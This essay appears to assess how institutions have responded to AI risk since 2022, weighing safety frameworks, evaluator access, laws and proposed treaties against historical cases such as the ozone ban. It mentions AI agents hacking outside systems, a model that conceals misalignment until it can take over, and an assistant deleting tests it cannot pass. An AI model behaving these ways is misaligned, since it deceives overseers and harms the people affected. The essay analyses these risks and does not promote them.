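In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. This was closer to what Yudkowsky means by a plan than most of what companies have published, because it had a goal, a deadline and a budget. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power.

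A dispute at the same company in October 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said that they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, which he considered part of the job.

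Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have legitimate secrets that an evaluator needs to know. Either way, the dispute affects how useful outside evaluation is, because an evaluator learns much less from people who are afraid to talk, and the three researchers fear that the company's communications about the firings have discouraged open disagreement. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or within the company, but it does not clearly protect those who talk to a private evaluator.

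Internal warnings may also go unheeded. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, staff noticed the flaw in advance, as Yudkowsky wants, but their warnings did not prevent the hacking.

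### What is still pending

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

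The third bill comes closest to addressing the complaint about time, but most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The AI Futures Project expects that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would be more useful for #4 than one among Western countries. So far, the compact is only a proposal for principles.

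### How the four complaints stand

The table leaves out everything that is only pending.

| Complaint | Strongest change since June 2022 | Does it bind? | Has it survived a conflict with profit? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a plan (#42) | Large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks | Yes, but developers write the frameworks | Partly. Companies have held back models, but four weakened their pledges to pause | Better |
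| Nobody can judge the research (#38, #40) | METR staff work inside Anthropic and can publish what they find | Only by agreement with one company | Partly. Anthropic gave up its veto but redacts a lot | Somewhat better |
| Lethal capabilities will spread (#4) | The US government suspended a leading model and restricts chip exports | Yes | Yes | Little better, since no agreement restrains the leaders |
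| Time is short (#4) | Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks | No | Barely tested | Hardly better |

The improvement is greatest where companies have to give up the least. Writing a framework takes a few employees some months, and giving evaluators access risks embarrassment and leaks. A delay long enough to matter would make a company lose its place in the market, and stopping proliferation would require rivals and foreign governments to accept the same limits.

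### What optimists and pessimists can claim

Optimists can point to rapid change since 2022. Victoria Krakovna, who ran the DeepMind survey, later reviewed it in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, apparently around the end of 2023. On the survey's crux about global cooperation, she wrote that governance had made a lot of progress that year and many more people had endorsed the risks, which made her "somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation than a year ago". Her team was by then working on basically all the responses it had listed in 2022, including cooperation to avoid unaligned AGI.

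She was looking back on one unusually good year. In the three years since, Europe, California and New York have adopted new laws, but an executive order was revoked and companies weakened their pledges. Someone who extrapolated from 2023 would have been about right on legislation but too hopeful about voluntary restraint.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a mechanism for further improvement that he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He also argues that the risks of AI depend on people's choices and that the right choices can make those risks very small. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports the mechanism. But companies also seem to copy one another's exceptions, and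 Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

Pessimists doubt that the right choices are of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks it would probably take an international agreement too. By his standard, none of the changes in the table is large enough.

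The pessimists' strongest claim, that voluntary measures gave way when they became burdensome, is nearly right. Anthropic abandoned its promise when it foresaw a burdensome pause, rather than during one. It wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It kept the safeguards it could manage. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with modestly stronger safeguards and with helping to inspire the laws that followed, but says Anthropic changed its requirements somewhat when they were inconvenient.

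How much anyone should conclude from the gains depends on whether they include hard measures as well as easy ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2022 gave even odds that these failures could be fixed in time. Suppose also that easy measures, such as frameworks and testing institutes, had a 90% chance of appearing by 2026 if the failures were fixable and an 80% chance if they weren't. A hard measure, such as a binding restraint on the leading developers, had a 40% chance if the failures were fixable and a 10% chance if they weren't. If both kinds of measure had appeared, the probability that the failures were fixable should rise to about 82%. If only the easy kind appeared, it should fall slightly, to about 43%.

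The record so far lies between those two outcomes. The suspension of Fable 5 and the EU's power to fine developers go beyond easy measures, but nobody has yet had to accept a long delay. The changes since 2022 therefore show that institutions can respond to AI to some extent, but they are much weaker evidence that institutions can respond on the scale that #4 requires.

### Change follows what people can see

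Most of the changes came after AI had done something that people outside the field could not ignore.

| What people saw | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Britain's safety institute, November 2023 | About 12 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | About 32 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | About 37 months |
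| Claude Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks, spring 2026 | Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | About 2 months |
| AI agents hacking outside systems, summer 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | About 2 months |

ChatGPT was not the only cause of the laws in the table, and the EU had begun work on its Act before 2022. Officials and companies could act within weeks when they used existing powers or made voluntary promises, but new legal duties took about three years. At the rate METR reports for late 2026, time horizons would double almost nine times in 32 months, increasing more than 400-fold. This is the best support for the pessimists' claim that AI moves faster than law.

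Visible events matter so much partly because a company considering a slowdown wants evidence that will also persuade its rivals and the government to act. If it slows down, it bears the losses itself but shares the benefit with everyone. Anthropic had hoped that its capability thresholds would provide this evidence, but found that ambiguous test results made "a weak external case" for action by others. It wrote in February that government engagement was not happening organically as AI crossed such thresholds. Four months later the response was much faster. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a single week in June with a White House executive order on advanced AI, a proposal from OpenAI for federal rules and a bipartisan draft bill. By then a model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and people could see the danger without interpreting a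 test score.

Executives also respond to events. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists as its first reason for slowing down that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly that summer. Amodei had worried about AI's risks for a decade, but it took a sudden, visible change to make him call for a slower pace.

This pattern is reassuring if dangerous systems give warnings that people survive, because each incident would then prompt better rules before the next, larger one. It is much less reassuring if Yudkowsky is right in #13 that some problems stay hidden until a system is already dangerous. If a model behaved well until it could take over, institutions would have no earlier incident to learn from, and any response to its first visible failure would come too late.

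One way around this is to respond to capability instead of harm. People may be unable to see a model's goals, but they can usually see that it has become much better at AI research or cyberattacks. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations works this way, because a developer's duties begin before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic's original policy did too, but the part that would have required a pause did not last. Companies and governments seem willing to accept reports and tests based on capability alone, but so far not a long delay.

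Warnings from smaller failures may also help with larger ones. The evaluators now inside Anthropic got their access partly because of the incidents of 2026, and they can look for problems that nobody has seen yet. How much they find depends on whether hidden misalignment resembles the failures they know about, a question on which Christiano and Yudkowsky have long disagreed.

Fixing visible problems could weaken the pressure for reform. If developers train their models not to hack outside systems, politicians will have fewer incidents to respond to, whether or not the models' goals have improved. Legal duties that take effect when a model reaches a fixed level of capability would still apply in years with few incidents, but legislators will probably have to pass them while they still remember serious ones.

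## Would almost any civilization fail in these ways?

Since 2022, companies and governments have mostly acted on AI after something visible happened. That may be a weakness of our own institutions, or it may be how any civilization would treat a technology like this. People who call an institutional failure contingent can mean three different things:

- It could have gone otherwise.
- People can change it now.
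- People can change it in time, before somebody builds a lethal system.

A problem that was once easy to avoid may be hard to fix later. Australia's colonies could easily have agreed on one railway gauge in the nineteenth century, but the country still has several because converting track is expensive. A problem that can be fixed may also take too long to fix, since a country can learn to make vaccines but not in the week after an outbreak starts. Other problems are almost inevitable but easy to correct, such as short sight, which can be corrected with glasses.

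Arguments about AI often support one of these claims but conclude another. Dario Amodei's point that the risks depend on people's choices suggests that the outcome could be different, but it doesn't show that enough people will choose differently within a few years. Pessimists make the opposite mistake if they explain how competition produced a failure and conclude that nobody can fix it. Airlines also face competitive pressure to skimp on maintenance, yet flying is very safe.

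### Why no civilization has veterans of AGI

The best argument that almost any civilization would fail in these ways starts from #37. In the copy that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky argues that the AGI field can't produce cynical veterans as other fields do, because its first major failure would kill everyone.

This argument applies to any civilization. If the first major failure is fatal, every civilization has to approach AGI without anyone who has lived through such a failure.

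Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). His examples are projects in which experienced teams had only one try and failed. NASA designed its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept new software by radio, so that engineers could fix problems from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not send a correction. NASA later lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because propellant vapours had leaked and built up during an 11-month flight that no test on Earth could fully reproduce.

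NASA survived these losses, though, and flew copies of several of Mars Observer's instruments on a later probe, which reached Mars in 1997. Yudkowsky's third example is of French generals who learned the wrong lesson from fighting in the First World War. They built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that would have worked very well in that war. In 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, which the French had expected to slow an army long enough for them to move troops there. People with years of experience with weaker AI systems could be just as overconfident about stronger ones.

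A commenter replied that critics dispute only how much people can learn before the first critical try, which is a matter of degree. The same point limits the claim in #37. No civilization will have veterans of the final failure, but one that has been through serious, survivable failures will have people with some of the same experience, such as the OpenAI staff who dealt with the Hugging Face incident. Yudkowsky also advises people in #37 to adopt the veteran's pessimism in advance, so even on his account a civilization without veterans can avoid the optimism.

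Another cause of optimism among builders is that optimists are the ones who choose to build. Yudkowsky writes that the heads of AI companies have been through a filter that removes people who recognize when a project is beyond them. This filter would work even if most people were sensible. Suppose 20 groups could build a lethal system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 88%. If the law also required approval from two independent reviewers, each as fallible as the builders, the chance would fall to about 2%. Real reviewers would share some of the builders' tests and assumptions, so they would help less. But the example shows how this failure can arise in almost any civilization where builders decide for themselves, and that a fairly ordinary rule would still make it much less likely.

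### Products that sell without alignment

Christiano gives a different reason to expect these failures in almost any civilization. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he notes that humanity often settles hard disagreements about method slowly, by seeing what works. A manufacturer can't sell an aeroplane that won't fly, so it has to solve that problem first. He expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late.

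This is why he expects institutions to suffer much more than the science. Researchers still have plenty to work on, including open theoretical questions and interpretability standards that nobody can yet meet. The trouble starts when a manager has to decide whether to wait for the answers. The product is ready to sell, and the research may take years. The case for waiting also rests on careful reasoning about a system that doesn't exist yet, and organizations find it much harder to agree about that than about a product that has just failed.

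Customers demand some alignment, since they don't want a coding assistant that deletes the tests it can't pass. But they pay for good behaviour they can see. A model that behaved well only because it had never had a chance to take over would satisfy them.

If Christiano is right, a technical fact produces the institutional failure. #37 has the same structure, because a fact about AI, that the first failure is lethal, leaves the profession without veterans. The technical and institutional items on the list can't be fully separated, because a discovery about AI could repair institutions. If misaligned systems turned out to be commercially useless at every level of ability, companies would have to solve alignment to make money, and much of the conflict between profit and safety would disappear.

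However, the technical fact doesn't determine how well a civilization copes with it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, also worked perfectly for their buyers while damaging the ozone layer, but governments stopped companies from making them.

### The comparison with Apollo

Some people think our civilization is doing much worse than it had to. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, uses the Apollo programme as his example of how people solve a hard problem and the response to COVID as his example of failure. Apollo's engineers worked out minute details, ran many simulations and planned for remote possibilities. He sees nothing resembling this in the work on alignment. If people solve alignment in time, he writes, it will be through luck. He doesn't see how the probability of extinction could be below 25% on the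 current path.

Dickens supports this with a long list of complaints about AI companies and researchers. He later said that he had made many strong claims and spent minimal time justifying them. The list is still useful for asking how much of the failure is due to structure, choice or luck. As a rough test, if companies with different owners, values and governments all do the same thing, the cause is probably structural, and if only some do it, it is more likely a choice. The test is imperfect because AI companies hire from and copy one another, so they could all make the same avoidable mistake.

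By this test, some of the most serious complaints are mainly structural. Dickens says that AI capabilities get more than 100 times as much investment as safety, that every leading company with an alignment plan wants AI to carry it out, and that companies drop safety promises when these become hard to keep. We would expect roughly this if customers pay for capability and any delay by one company benefits its rivals. Dickens also complains that pessimists don't reach powerful positions at AI companies, which is hardly surprising because people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone are unlikely to start companies to build it.

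Other complaints are about choices. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agreements that stopped some former employees from criticizing them, and both backed away from these in 2024 after people found out. Dickens also accuses researchers of treating a failure to find deception as evidence that there is none. Better training and outside review could make that mistake less common without slowing anyone down much. His claim that AI companies are "allergic to technical philosophy" is at least exaggerated, since Anthropic employs several philosophers.

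OpenAI's history is the best candidate for a failure caused by bad luck. Its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A better-prepared board might have prevailed. But the company's structure also affected the outcome, because more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them had a financial stake in its commercial success.

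Dickens can imagine a world in which companies still race but take the problem seriously enough to bring the risk below 25%. So he must think the avoidable failures matter a good deal even if the race continues. The Apollo program gives this view some support, because its engineers were careful even though they were racing the Soviet Union.

But Apollo also had the kind of feedback that #37 and Christiano say AI lacks. NASA could not claim success unless astronauts landed on the Moon and came home, with the world watching, so it had to solve the problem. It also learned from a fire that killed three astronauts during a launch-pad test in January 1967, and spent more than 20 months redesigning the spacecraft and its procedures before it flew another crew. The contrast with AI is therefore partly due to the kind of problem, and even a more serious civilization would have to work on AI without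 the feedback that NASA had.

### Four earlier dangers

Other dangers offer a better test than Apollo, because companies or governments had reasons to ignore them.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had settled what caused the hole. The first version required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but later amendments phased them out. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes its success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and financial and technical help that made cooperation attractive to developing countries.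 DuPont, the largest producer, could also make money from the replacements. Cheating was also detectable. In 2018 scientists sampling the air found that someone was still producing a banned gas. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

Commercial aviation became safe more gradually. Two of the first jet airliners, de Havilland Comets, broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank, pressurized it repeatedly until it split, and showed that metal fatigue was the cause. By one estimate, the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends aviation's system of technical standards, accident investigations and airworthiness assessments as a model for AI. But much of the knowledge behind this system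 comes from crashes, which leave plenty of people alive to study them. The system can also get worse. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, after the American regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing, which was hurrying to compete with Airbus.

Nuclear arms control has had large but late successes. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals by about 85% since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though people disagree about how much the treaty did to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the treaty and its inspectors among the strongest precedents for binding limits on AI. Where inspection is impractical, researchers cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) look instead to shared norms, openness between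 rivals and communities of experts.

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima, and they needed luck to avoid nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. We can study the history of arms control because no such incident led to a nuclear war, so our survival makes the institutions look safer than they were.

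COVID is Dickens's example of failure, but countries fared very differently. By the end of 2021 the disease had killed more than 800,000 people in the United States, or about 2,500 per million, and about 50 in New Zealand, or 10 per million. New Zealand's remoteness helped, but it also closed its border early and enforced a strict lockdown. Companies developed effective vaccines in under a year. Many of the deaths in the worst-hit countries could therefore have been avoided. Preparation for the next pandemic has been slower. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, and postponed a disputed part about sharing dangerous pathogens.

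New Zealand protected its own people while other governments failed, but no country can protect itself in that way if a careless developer abroad builds an AI system that kills everyone.

| Danger | Visible harm | Few producers | Substitute | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | A measured hole, but few identifiable victims | Yes | Other gases, within years | Air samples |
| Unsafe airliners | Crashes | Yes | Safer aircraft do the same job | Inspections, wreckage and flight recorders |
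| Nuclear weapons | Two destroyed cities | Yes | Alliances and smaller arsenals | Satellites and inspectors |
| COVID | Millions of deaths | No, anyone could spread it | Vaccines, after about a year | Tests, which missed many cases |
| Lethal AI | Smaller incidents only | Yes, for now | Weaker AI, for many uses | Possible for large data centres, but not for a model's goals |

### How much of this AI has

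Four cases can't establish a rule, but they cast doubt on the idea that visible harm is enough to make governments respond well. COVID did far more visible harm than the ozone hole, and governments handled it worse. The successes are more alike in having few producers and workable verification.

AI may not produce a useful warning. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that no such warning will lead to an adequate response. The discussion of *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which people sceptical about AI risk would have raised their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%, even after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They may have expected a strong public reaction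 to such incidents to reduce the later danger, which would make the small change less alarming.

AI compares better on the number of producers, because only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, and they need huge data centres to do it. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* warns that better chips and algorithms could end this advantage within a few years. Ozone diplomats didn't have this problem, because CFC factories were not about to become much smaller.

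Another problem is that no company can offer investors a safe superintelligence in the way that DuPont could offer its customers a substitute gas. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe applications of AI. Those applications could satisfy many users, but not investors who are paying for something much more powerful.

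These conditions affect whether people can change course, but people also need enough time to do it. Governments took 13 years to get from Molina and Rowland's warning to the Montreal Protocol. Counting from May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about extinction risk, the same pace would produce an AI treaty in 2036. That is nine years after the AI Futures Project's date for AI that can replace the best AI researchers (2027), but 14 years before the median expert's date for a similar milestone in the June 2026 survey (2050). Whether the pace of the ozone response would be fast enough for AI therefore depends on which forecast is right.

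### Why pessimists campaign for a halt

The best-known pessimists act as if the political failure can be reversed. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, published in *Time* in 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium, with governments enforcing it by airstrike if a rogue data centre violated it. He and Soares made the case at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The *Resources for Chapter 13*, which accompany the chapter "Shut It Down", describe a long global ban on advanced AI development as the only real path forward. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research similarly concludes that every course carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe except one, in which humanity develops the ability to monitor and restrict AI development and probably uses it.

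A campaign for a ban presupposes that governments could agree to one and enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they might in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also from the book's website. A leader who understood that a superintelligence would kill its builders too would want to help enforce a treaty out of fear. They point out that North Korea broke international rules to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because even reckless leaders rarely seek their own destruction. If one country's leaders didn't understand the danger, an alliance of major powers that understood it could deter them.

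The argument is weakest on how certain of the danger leaders would have to be. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a state might gamble if it expected a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance that everyone dies. Many researchers who worry about extinction put the risk closer to 5% than to certainty, so a leader who consulted widely might well still find racing attractive. But that leader would also have a reason to restrain rivals, whose projects would impose the same 5% risk without offering the same power. A treaty could therefore work without shared certainty, as nuclear treaties do, but it would need better verification because each side would be tempted to cheat.

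Yudkowsky used to be more doubtful about laws. In a 2016 interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said he saw no reasonable law that could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, from April 2026, he cites the slow spread of nuclear weapons as proof that the world can restrain a technology without a global tyranny, though "not easily, not trivially". A ban probably looks more practical now partly because the leading models turned out to need enormous data centres full of specialized chips, which governments can find. If so, the political failure has become easier to repair for a technical reason, and further technical progress could reverse that. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the question of how governments could stop everyone without spyware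 on every computer with "By acting soon", and similarly warns that more breakthroughs might make stopping effectively impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that what is possible may still be unlikely. They write that they don't yet know whether world leaders will believe them. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they report encouraging private talks with American officials, one of whom feared that self-improving AI could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years. But they also say that time is plausibly short and that humanity is not responding appropriately. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky said he would call the book a success if it contributed to an effective international treaty, and that anything less would be a sad consolation prize. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Soares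 argued for a halt by the United States, China and other countries, and talked about mourning the future that humanity may lose. In Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, ethicists at the University of Texas agree with the book that incentives and wishful thinking are driving AI developers forward, but are less hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that anyone can stop them.

A person can consistently campaign for something they expect to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 70% chance of surviving if governments agree to a halt and a 1% chance if they don't. If the campaign raises the chance of a halt from 2% to 5%, it nearly doubles the chance of survival, from about 2.4% to 4.5%, though everyone still probably dies.

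The campaign does rule out the view that civilizations like ours fail in these ways and can do nothing about it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that monitoring can't last forever, and say that a delay of eighty years, about as long as the world has managed nuclear weapons, might well be enough, so they don't need a permanent repair. But they need governments to act on a danger that has not yet killed anyone on a large scale. Governments did roughly that for the ozone layer in 1987, when there were few producers to regulate and a substitute was on the way.
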